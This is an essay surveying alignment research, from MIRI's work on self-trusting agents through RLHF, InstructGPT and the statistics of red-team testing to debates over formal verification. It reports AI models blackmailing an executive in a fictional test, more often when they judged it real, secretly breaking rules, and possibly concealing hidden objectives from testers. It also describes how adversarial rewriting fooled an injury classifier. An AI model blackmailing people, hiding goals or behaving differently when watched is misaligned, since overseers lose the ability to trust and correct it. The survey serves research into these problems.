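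The reviewers doubted that the difficulty the proofs exposed would affect a reasoner that does not use proofs, which matters if the proofs were only a means to understanding. One reviewer referred to Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Christiano argued that people trust their own judgment because it has mostly been right, without relying on an axiom. An AI could treat its own conclusions, or a successor's, as strong but not conclusive evidence, as it would a wise colleague's opinion. If it shared people's values and estimated things as well as they do, it would judge a proposed successor about as well as they would.

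He also questioned whether small risks from each self-modification would add up to a large one. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and it can then redo the earlier work. The relevant number of changes is therefore in the tens, and ten changes with a 0.1 per cent risk each carry a total risk of only about 1 per cent. Engineers could also test each version and use older versions to monitor newer ones.

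Soares accepted that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, but replied that a rule of thumb that approximates an unsound method will probably be unsound too. The procrastination paradox gives his reply some support, since the button story doesn't depend on formal logic. Overall, though, Christiano's case seems stronger on the question of proof. Its main weakness is that it assumes the first agent already shares people's values, and getting an agent to do so is most of the alignment problem.

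### The change of direction

*2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI's senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, might come sooner than they had believed. One reason was that DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go players without, in their view, any large conceptual advance. Earlier AGI would also be more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Both considerations changed which research could be useful in time, so MIRI planned to spend part of the year on new, unpublished directions.

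Soares (2018) outlined the new research directions in *2018 Update*. They included writing software to test ideas and looking for a new basis for optimization that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. The aim was still "deconfusion", MIRI's term for getting clear enough about a subject to stop talking nonsense about it. The new work was also attractive because good engineers could contribute, whereas the older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI's work on the theory of agents continued alongside. MIRI did not replace proofs with experiments on trained networks, which Soares expected to remain too opaque to align. In 2020, MIRI scaled back the new directions as well.

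In the same post, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not putting much time into writing papers. He gave no details, so readers can't tell from the post whether he had solved the problem, but the announcement does show that it had become a much lower priority.

### Stalled mathematics, or a different kind of AI

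There is little evidence that MIRI stopped because the mathematics had stalled. MIRI rated its own progress on Vingean reflection at 3 out of 5 for 2015 and 4 for 2016, the last full year before the change. It had predicted only 1 for 2016. Soares also predicted 1 for 2017, partly because he expected researchers to spend few hours on the subject.

Only the work with proofs had slowed, and the broader line of research was still producing results with other methods. MIRI reported that most of the progress on Vingean reflection had come from probabilistic reasoning and from fixed points, which are self-consistent solutions to problems where a belief depends on itself. One example is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI's decision theorists were moving from provability to these tools for the same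 reason.

The rise of trained networks explains the timing better, but MIRI changed course more than a year before the first GPT model, because its staff expected AGI to come sooner and to look more like existing systems. The success of neural networks left them less time to turn a theory of reasoning into something developers could use. It didn't refute their view of what AI would be like, since they had never expected real agents to run on proofs.

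Language models made the original problem even less pressing. When a company replaces one model with another, people train and test the new model, then decide whether to use it. The old model doesn't have to prove anything about the new one, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't come up.

A little of this work continues. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) places Vingean reflection under "robust delegation", the wider problem of how an agent can hand over a task to a successor that may be smarter. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since proved basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. His practical concern is that a capable system might have a motive to remove its own safeguards or to manipulate people into removing them. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this agenda, asked whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty, and suggested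 assuming that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. The system would then never have to approve a change to its own standards of reasoning.

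## The move to experiments on language models

A proof that an AI assistant does what people want requires a formal statement of what they want, and nobody could write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem. Developers collect people's judgments of a system's behaviour and train the system towards the behaviour those people prefer. This gave alignment researchers a method they could test on real systems. But an experiment shows only how a system behaved during testing, so it can miss the rare or hidden failures that worry alignment researchers most.

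### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, which is easy for a game that keeps score. It isn't clear what formula, based on a robot's sensor readings, would reward it for scrambling an egg, but a person can easily see whether the egg is scrambled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used judgments of this sort to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

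The person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie, or skip the pair if they can't compare the clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much harder to give consistent scores.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a reward to each moment of a clip, and the rewards add up to a total R. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

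exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 73 per cent. Chess ratings turn the difference between two players' scores into a chance of winning in much the same way. The error of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, so here it is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of these errors. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one choice in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent.

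Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, the network that chooses the actions, to maximise the predicted reward. These steps run in parallel, so as the policy improves, people compare clips of its newer behaviour, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too.

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. The researchers did not know how to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

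The experiments also showed that the method could fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, because the reward model then learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of Russell's assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. They measured how well the method worked but proved nothing about the result.

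### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page rather than to do what a user asks, so it might respond to an instruction with more instructions of the same kind.

The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking was an efficient use of their time because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons with the same formula as in 2017, applied to whole answers instead of clips.

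In the third stage, the model answered a further 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Training pushed the model towards answers y to prompts x with high values of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave the answer before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the starting point. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. Without the penalty, the model could move towards strange answers that r scores too highly, as the Pong player did with its endless rallies.

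Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent. But InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and when prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions.

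RLHF raises the average of r over a sample of prompts, whereas the requirement from the earlier discussion of reward models was that r(q, f(q)) ≥ c for every question q. Because RLHF doesn't have to meet that requirement, nobody has to search through all possible texts, and the method works on a model of any size that people can train. But a model with a high average can still give a terrible answer to a rare question.

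Researchers who ran experiments still faced problems of definition. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not measure honesty directly because they had no way to infer the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. They acknowledged that this captures only a small part of honesty. They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much guessing about how someone would use it, and asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. They could run their experiments with rough substitutes and report the faults, whereas someone writing a formal specification ψ for honesty has to solve these problems before starting the proof.

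The contractors who supplied the data were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted 70 per cent of the other contractors' choices. That is nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other, so much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and to their own, since they wrote the contractors' instructions, but did not claim that these were the right preferences to use.

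### Intent in ordinary language

Comparisons are a slow way to convey a rule. It is easier for a company to write down that its assistant must never reveal private addresses than to rely on thousands of rankings to convey this. OpenAI had already given its InstructGPT contractors extensive written instructions. Developers have since begun to write such instructions for the models themselves.

Anthropic introduced a training method called constitutional AI in December 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a written principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revisions. A model also compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons replace some of the human ones used to train the reward model. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, including whose instructions come first when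 a developer and a user disagree. Later that year it described training models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them before answering. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, a large part of which explains the reasons for its guidance.

No verifier can take "be honest" as its specification. But a language model has learned from a great deal of text how people use the word "honest", and can often apply it sensibly to cases that the instruction's writers never thought of. Outsiders can also read the documents that contain such instructions and object to them, as they could with a formal specification.

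Deciding whether an answer complies with such a document requires judgment. If the judge is another language model trained on similar text, it may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Xie and colleagues had the same worry about their specification networks, so they wanted to train them on different data.

### Fast results, real models and laboratory jobs

Experiments of this kind were quick and cheap from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a system to play an Atari game took about a day and $25 of computing. The roughly 5,000 comparisons it needed took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A researcher could test an improvement to the method within days. By contrast, the proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and a researcher working on the Löbian obstacle had no experiment to run.

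The InstructGPT team worked on current systems partly because this gave them a "clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not", which they considered essential for refining alignment methods. It also forced them to keep up with progress in machine learning. They described earlier alignment research as rather abstract and cited a MIRI paper as an example of theoretical work. They admitted that researchers who work on current systems don't directly face the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but they noted that several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a building block.

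RLHF required little computation compared with the initial training of a large model. The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, about sixty times as much. Ouyang and colleagues therefore argued that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model. They also found they could avoid most of the loss of other skills that RLHF caused. They thought this mattered because developers might not adopt a safety method that made their models less capable.

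For a company, the same work improved a product and counted as alignment research. It also required resources that few others had. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so a researcher who wanted to retrain the model in new ways more or less had to work there. Five of the 2017 paper's six authors gave OpenAI or DeepMind as their affiliation, and the InstructGPT paper was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. The laboratories' models, computing power and salaries probably drew people towards experiments who might otherwise have done theory or verification. This is an inference from who did the work and the resources it required, as neither paper gives such a motive.

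Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a related argument about the evidence that regulators accept. They describe an "incentive gradient" in which pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries, and the ease of running behavioural tests all favour testing what a model does over investigating how it works. They also suspect that once a law accepts such tests as evidence, later laws will probably copy it. They present this as a reason to expect the pattern to last, and say they have not proved that the incentives cause it.

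### What a clean record of tests allows

Suppose testers try an assistant on 10,000 prompts and it never does anything seriously harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000.

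The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For any number n of clean tests, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If people use the assistant 10 million times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't rule out 3,000. Lowering the bound to one harmful answer in 10 million uses would take about 30 million clean tests.

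This rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. Even a perfect score leaves an upper bound of about one in 174 on the rate of harmful answers.

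In practice the bound is usually weaker than this, because test prompts are not independent. Writers tend to produce many variants of a few ideas, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then n prompts carry about as much information as 0.29n independent ones. For 10,000 clean tests, that raises the upper bound to roughly 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 harmful answers in 10 million uses. (Kaur warns that putting the smaller number into the formula is only an approximation.)

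The rule of three also assumes that the testers decided in advance how many tests to run. If they stop once the results look good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound that remains valid even when the results determine when testing ends. It bounds the probability that the next input will reveal a failure not seen before, so it is useful even after testing has found some failures. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from a single source.

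All these bounds apply only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean record puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in practice. All the failures might lie among inputs that are common in real use and almost absent from the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only 0.06 with the real queries. Some gap is expected, since test prompts that imitate attackers should differ from ordinary conversation. Kaur says that nobody seems to have a large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

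A theorem depends in the same way on its φ, but within φ it covers even the one case in 10 million.

### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to get a system much closer to never failing, without a proof. Paul Christiano proposed the project, which used adversarial training, another of the methods in his 2018 post. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail, developers train the system on those inputs, and the adversary then searches for new ones.

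*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which "catastrophe" meant an injury in a story. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury to a character. A second network, the classifier, estimated the probability that the fourth sentence did so, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was too high.

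Ziegler explained the choice of task in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He thought research eventually had to deal with goals that nobody can formally specify. If a program can check for failure, researchers may also be tempted to run the check far more often than they could ask a person. Rohin Shah had raised the same concern in his exchange with Christiano.

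The researchers attacked the classifier in several ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages that it scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce thousands more. Contractors then rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the successful examples.

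They also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury. This threw out about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could always generate another, and people judged the accepted sentences to be almost as good as unfiltered ones.

Contractors labelled 100,033 new passages to test the classifiers, and 2,447 of these contained an injury. The classifier with no adversarial training missed 2 of the 2,447, and the others missed 2 or 3. Adversarial training had made no measurable difference on ordinary passages, and even 100,000 labelled examples were too few to show whether one classifier was better than another. With 2 misses in 2,447, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 390. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure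 high reliability.

The results against deliberate attack were better. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Attacks therefore took about twice as long, but still less than an hour on average. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes on a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury.

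In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, such as 99.999 per cent. He thought their definition of injury had been too broad and that much of the effort had therefore gone into borderline cases. He also doubted that the task resembled the failures that most worried him. A small classifier can miss an injury because it misunderstands a sentence, whereas a system must be very capable to hack its own data centre and hide the evidence. Ziegler expected such actions to be a narrow set that a system is unlikely to take by accident, and so perhaps easier to train away.

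The experiment shows how quickly testing reaches its limits, even for a simple task with a budget for 100,000 labelled examples. It covered only one classifier, of 304 million parameters, so it can't show that adversarial training will never reach very high reliability, and the researchers did not claim that it did. To improve measurement, Ziegler and colleagues suggested computing an upper bound with semidefinite programming, the technique DeepMind's verification group had used for its robustness proofs in 2020. They therefore saw a use for verification, although no one has a way to apply such bounds to arbitrary stories. For their next project they chose simple tasks on which a program could check for failure, because this gave much faster feedback than working with contractors.

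### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The assumption that tests resemble use is hardest to defend when the system can tell the two apart and behaves differently in each. Unlike image classifiers, which can't do this in any meaningful sense, language models increasingly can, because their training data includes a great deal of text about how people test language models.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. Given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models spotted tests more easily when the tested model had to carry out a task with tools than when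 it had a conversation.

Anthropic's experiments that year provided some evidence that models might behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers put models in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company and gave them a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

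A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, came closer to establishing cause and effect. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against deceiving people. The rate at which it secretly broke rules in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It secretly broke rules less often when the researchers added such remarks to its reasoning, and more often when they removed them. They said they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

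This weakens test results, and running more tests does not fix the problem. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate shrinks as the number of tests grows. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, more tests only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

### What red-teaming can establish

Kaur agrees with Seth and Sankarapu on much of this but draws different conclusions. Kaur argues that a test result is informative about some claims and not others, and that testers can tell which by calculating how far the result should change the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts, and the other is that it does so for 0.5 per cent. If n prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate against the lower are multiplied by (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. With 458 prompts this factor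 is about 0.1, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about ten times as likely as the higher.

The number of prompts needed grows as the harm gets rarer. To get the same tenfold change between rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, testers need about 46,000 clean prompts, and for rates ten times lower, about 460,000. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, and concludes that clean results cannot certify safety for harms below a certain rate, so companies should rely on other evidence. A company that uses language models to write and grade prompts could run more than 100,000, but half a million independent prompts would be much harder to produce.

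Kaur also claims that for fairly common harms, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1 per cent, a test with 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a run with one failure is also evidence for the lower rate, and a run with none is stronger evidence for it.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence of a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If they fail, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the same team would also break an acceptable model 85 per cent of the time, the factor is only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative figures. To get real ones, a laboratory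 would have to test the team on models it already knows to be unsafe, and Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report the results. The laboratory would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the experts sent hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depended on earlier answers.

Seth and Sankarapu are concerned with claims that this calculation can't help to assess. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. The record is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, and the odds don't change, however many tests there are. They accept that tests of behaviour are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about bias or the presence of a certain ability. But they point out that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives,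 and that independent testers can usually observe only its behaviour.

Instead of formal proofs, Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside testers get access to models' internal workings and use methods such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the numbers inside a network. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. This is impressive, but it is also a test result, and it applies to the kinds of deception that the experimenters knew how to produce. Extending it to a model with a real hidden objective requires assuming that such a model would look similar inside. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the study of models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

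### Imperfect evidence about real systems

Researchers who work by experiment can accept nearly all of these limits and still defend their choice, because formal methods offered no proof that GPT-3 is safe. The most careful proofs about a transformer concern a toy network, and the theorems about self-improving agents concern designs that nobody has built. InstructGPT had customers, and it was useful for them to know that it invented facts half as often as GPT-3, even though nobody could say how often it would do so on a new kind of question.

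Tests are also good at showing that something is wrong, because one failure refutes a claim about every input, even though a thousand successes can't prove it. They don't require a specification written beforehand, whereas a verifier looks only for violations of the specification ψ it was given. The researchers who watched the Pong player rally forever could see at once that it was not doing what they wanted, although they had not thought to forbid it.

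Kaur compares current AI testing with early drug trials. Regulators once took the absence of bad reactions in small trials as a sign that a drug was safe, and thalidomide was among the disasters that followed. They responded by demanding larger and better-designed trials rather than giving up on trials. The comparison partly supports the experimenters, but it fails for a system that can tell it is being tested, since a drug has the same effects whether or not anyone is studying it.

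The defence of experiments is strongest for trained networks, where nobody could offer a useful proof instead. It is weaker for the ordinary software around them, because people can prove things about real systems such as the seL4 kernel. A company can red-team a model and also verify the program that is supposed to keep the model from reaching the internet. The success of RLHF was a good reason to stop waiting for a formal definition of what people want, but it had no bearing on whether that program works.

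## Judgments about where effort counts most

Several people who accepted that verification was useful still argued that alignment researchers should leave it to others. Their argument was about leverage, meaning how much extra effort changes the outcome given what other people will do anyway. An essential task can offer little leverage if someone else is about to do it or if one more person would make no difference.

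### Christiano on contracts and proof tools

Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in an essay on computer security and alignment, which Quinn Dougherty quotes in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, his 2021 assessment of the field. Christiano expected the technical problems of controlling AI to appear first in computer security. But he thought that many security problems were not directly relevant to alignment, and neither was formal verification as a tool for building secure systems.

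Christiano made a partial exception for verified components. Developers can prove that one part of an AI system meets a formal specification for that part, called a contract. He thought that working out what kind of contract to aim for was relevant to alignment, but he was "less excited" about better ways of proving that a component meets a given contract.

Suppose part of an AI system passes proposed actions to a human reviewer. A contract could require that the system never carry out an action before the reviewer approves it. Engineers can already write that formally, and a better proof tool would help them check it. A more useful contract would also require that the reviewer get enough information to judge the action, but nobody knows how to write that formally, so the tool can't help. A researcher who found a precise version would help every developer, including those who test for it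 without proving it.

In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Christiano included verifying the properties of advanced systems among the subgoals of current alignment work, so he did not dismiss verification as a goal.

The weak point in Dougherty's argument is that tools can also help people find the right contract. A commenter on his essay cites Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, as suggesting that most of the value of formal methods comes from getting programmers to write specifications at all. The commenter says Amazon budgets time for its engineers to write TLA+ specifications. The engineers use software to check these specifications for faults such as deadlock, in which two processes wait for each other forever, but don't prove that their code matches them. Alignment researchers might use a similar tool to discover that a proposed contract permits something they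 don't want. The commenter offers this only as speculation and remains mildly pessimistic about verification as a career.

### Proving the design and proving the code

In June 2020 Arden Koehler of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours suggested that being an expert in formal verification might be a promising career, partly because better proof assistants could help with alignment. Rohin Shah was sceptical. Koehler asked him whether bugs in an advanced AI system might be serious, and whether proof assistants might sometimes succeed where ordinary mathematics was impractical.

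Shah answered by distinguishing between proving that a system's design has the properties people want and proving that the system they build matches the design. People usually do the first with ordinary mathematical proofs, which he thought were several orders of magnitude easier than going straight to a proof assistant. Formal verification checks the code against the design, and for a complex system the mathematical proof often supplies the specification. The proof of Russell's off-switch result, for example, takes a line of algebra, but proving that a particular robot's software calculates and compares the options correctly could take years.

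Shah mainly argued that once people have proved the design safe, a mismatch between design and code is very unlikely to produce an AI system that works against them. He struggled to think of a bug that would turn an otherwise harmless system into a powerful opponent. If a programmer accidentally put a minus sign in front of the reward, the system would pursue the opposite of its goal, but he expected people to notice long before it became a threat. A bug could also cause a disaster in a more ordinary way, for example if a computer turned an instruction to call Russia into an order to launch nuclear weapons. Shah thought this unlikely and not specific to alignment. He admitted his answer was not "super compelling", since it is hard to prove a negative.

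He also denied that proof assistants reduce mathematicians' work. Their automation mostly fills in details that a mathematician would not bother to write down, such as the fact that doubling a positive number makes it larger. He knew of one exception, a short but very unintuitive proof for which brute-force search worked better than human intuition. He could imagine using verification to check specifications that a network had learned, but he would have been surprised if anyone used proof assistants for this. He thought expertise in verification might be worthwhile for cybersecurity, but that someone with that aim should probably just become an expert in cybersecurity.

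Koehler found this somewhat persuasive. Asya Bergal, who had worked on proof assistants as an undergraduate, later replied that a non-trivial fraction of mathematical proofs contain errors, so with so much at stake it could be important to check the proof of the design by machine too. She considered verification an immature field and could imagine proof assistants becoming quicker to use than pen and paper. She also doubted that design and implementation would separate cleanly in real systems, and thought that much of the automation in proof assistants might carry over to learned specifications.

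Her doubt about the separation is especially relevant to trained networks. A programmer designs the training procedure, but no design specifies what the finished network will do, so even verified training code such as Certigrad can produce a network with the wrong goal. Shah's advice not to concentrate on the code still looks reasonable, though, because for a trained network his first task, proving the design safe, is as far out of reach as the second.

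Shah's argument is weaker when someone is looking for bugs to exploit. He asked whether a bug could turn a safe system against people. Software that confines a system already working against people has to withstand deliberate attack, and a single coding error may be enough to let the system out. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* calls making proven-correct software practical "a considerably less impossible problem" than many other parts of alignment, and expects it to happen in any future where people succeed in building aligned AI. That is a reason to want the work done, but not necessarily by alignment researchers.

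### Hoare's retrospect and Dougherty's estimate

Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, had come to a similar view of ordinary software. In 1995 he recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had predicted that programmers would gratefully accept formal methods as programs became larger and more critical to safety. Programs did grow, well beyond the scale that formal methods could comfortably handle, but the many failures nearly always came from inadequate analysis of requirements, which belongs to the world-spec gap, or from inadequate management. Hoare concluded that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve.

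A commenter on Dougherty's essay suspected that Hoare's observation held because most people who use software aren't trying to break it, so its edge cases rarely do much damage. Machine learning is different because training can exploit any mismatch between the intended goal and the programmed one. The commenter's example is a system that learned to land an aircraft on a carrier in a simulator. An overflow error, the same type that makes Java's absolute value negative, led it to crash into the deck at very high speed. A coding error did give this system the wrong goal, but the example partly supports Shah, who expected people to notice such behaviour before it became dangerous.

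In *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, Dougherty considered whether an expert in verification tools could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, leaving aside careers in information security. He put between two thirds and three quarters of his probability on "no", partly because he leaned towards the view that nobody will ever write down what makes an AI system safe, and partly because he saw no limit to how far Hoare's remark might apply. The remaining quarter to a third is a fairly high chance by the standards of careers meant to prevent a catastrophe, but whether it is high enough depends on what else the person could do.

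Dougherty explained his doubts with a scenario set in 2045. In this scenario, theorists had discovered a training method in 2035 that solved two central alignment problems, and companies were selling products based on it within a few years. Their programmers could turn the theory into code but never understood why it mattered, so under commercial pressure they let failures pass silently. Only in 2043 did a paper fully specify the method in formal terms and show how to certify a large software project against that specification. By then the uncertified products were everywhere, and nobody acted on the paper.

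The verification expert matters in this story only if theorists produce the breakthrough, companies fail to implement it rigorously on their own, and the expert can change what companies do. Dougherty thought the last assumption was the weakest, since publishing a paper doesn't make an industry adopt it. He noted that the outcome would be much better if the specification appeared a year after the discovery, before any products existed, because a standards body could then act first.

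Dougherty likewise expected the leverage of altruistic experts to depend on regulation. If governments enforce strict rules, companies will pay people to meet them, and altruists can work on something else. If the rules are weak or missing, altruists could build tools that the market doesn't supply, or push for stronger rules. But he thought it would be too late by the time companies deploy AI that transforms the economy. Verification would have no leverage under light regulation, and under heavy regulation people seeking money and status would crowd out the altruists. He therefore saw some promise in combining verification with policy expertise, on the off chance of being present when officials draft the rules.

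A commenter who had moved from machine learning for verification to alignment went further, writing that most people in the effective altruism movement who would be good at verification would be close enough to good at alignment to have more impact working on it directly. The commenter thought this could change if many more people took up theoretically motivated work on aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning. The argument depends on how scarce each skill is, and Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, describes a shortage of qualified verification specialists too, although he expects AI and automation to relieve it soon.

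Dougherty did not treat his estimate as final. In a comment three years later, he called his opinion "too confused and nuanced to write about", and by 2025 he was recommending proofs about some kinds of software.

### What funders looked for

Few funders seem to have publicly explained why they passed over verification, but some have published what they wanted to fund instead. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano listed criteria for one pool of alignment funding. He wanted work that would advance alignment more than AI in general, and that addressed irreversible harm to society's future rather than short-term problems. He expected to support topics outside mainstream machine learning research, or researchers with unusual backgrounds.

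He listed 20 topics he thought were interesting and particularly likely to be neglected. They include worst-case guarantees for learning systems, simple models of alignment that people can study formally, and how to define the "right" behaviour for an AI system at all. Tools for proving things are not on the list. This matches his essay, since several of the topics concern what a contract should specify and none concerns how to check one by machine. He warned that the list was incomplete and biased towards topics he considered important, so he was not necessarily rejecting proof tools by leaving them out.

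More recent advice to funders also favours other work. For *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to each rate some of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The report scores each area by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability, with a maximum of 25. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving a score of 19.7. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the top areas generally involved practical evaluation and monitoring rather than theory. For anyone with less than $10 million to spend over two years, IAPS recommends evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and work on systems with several agents.

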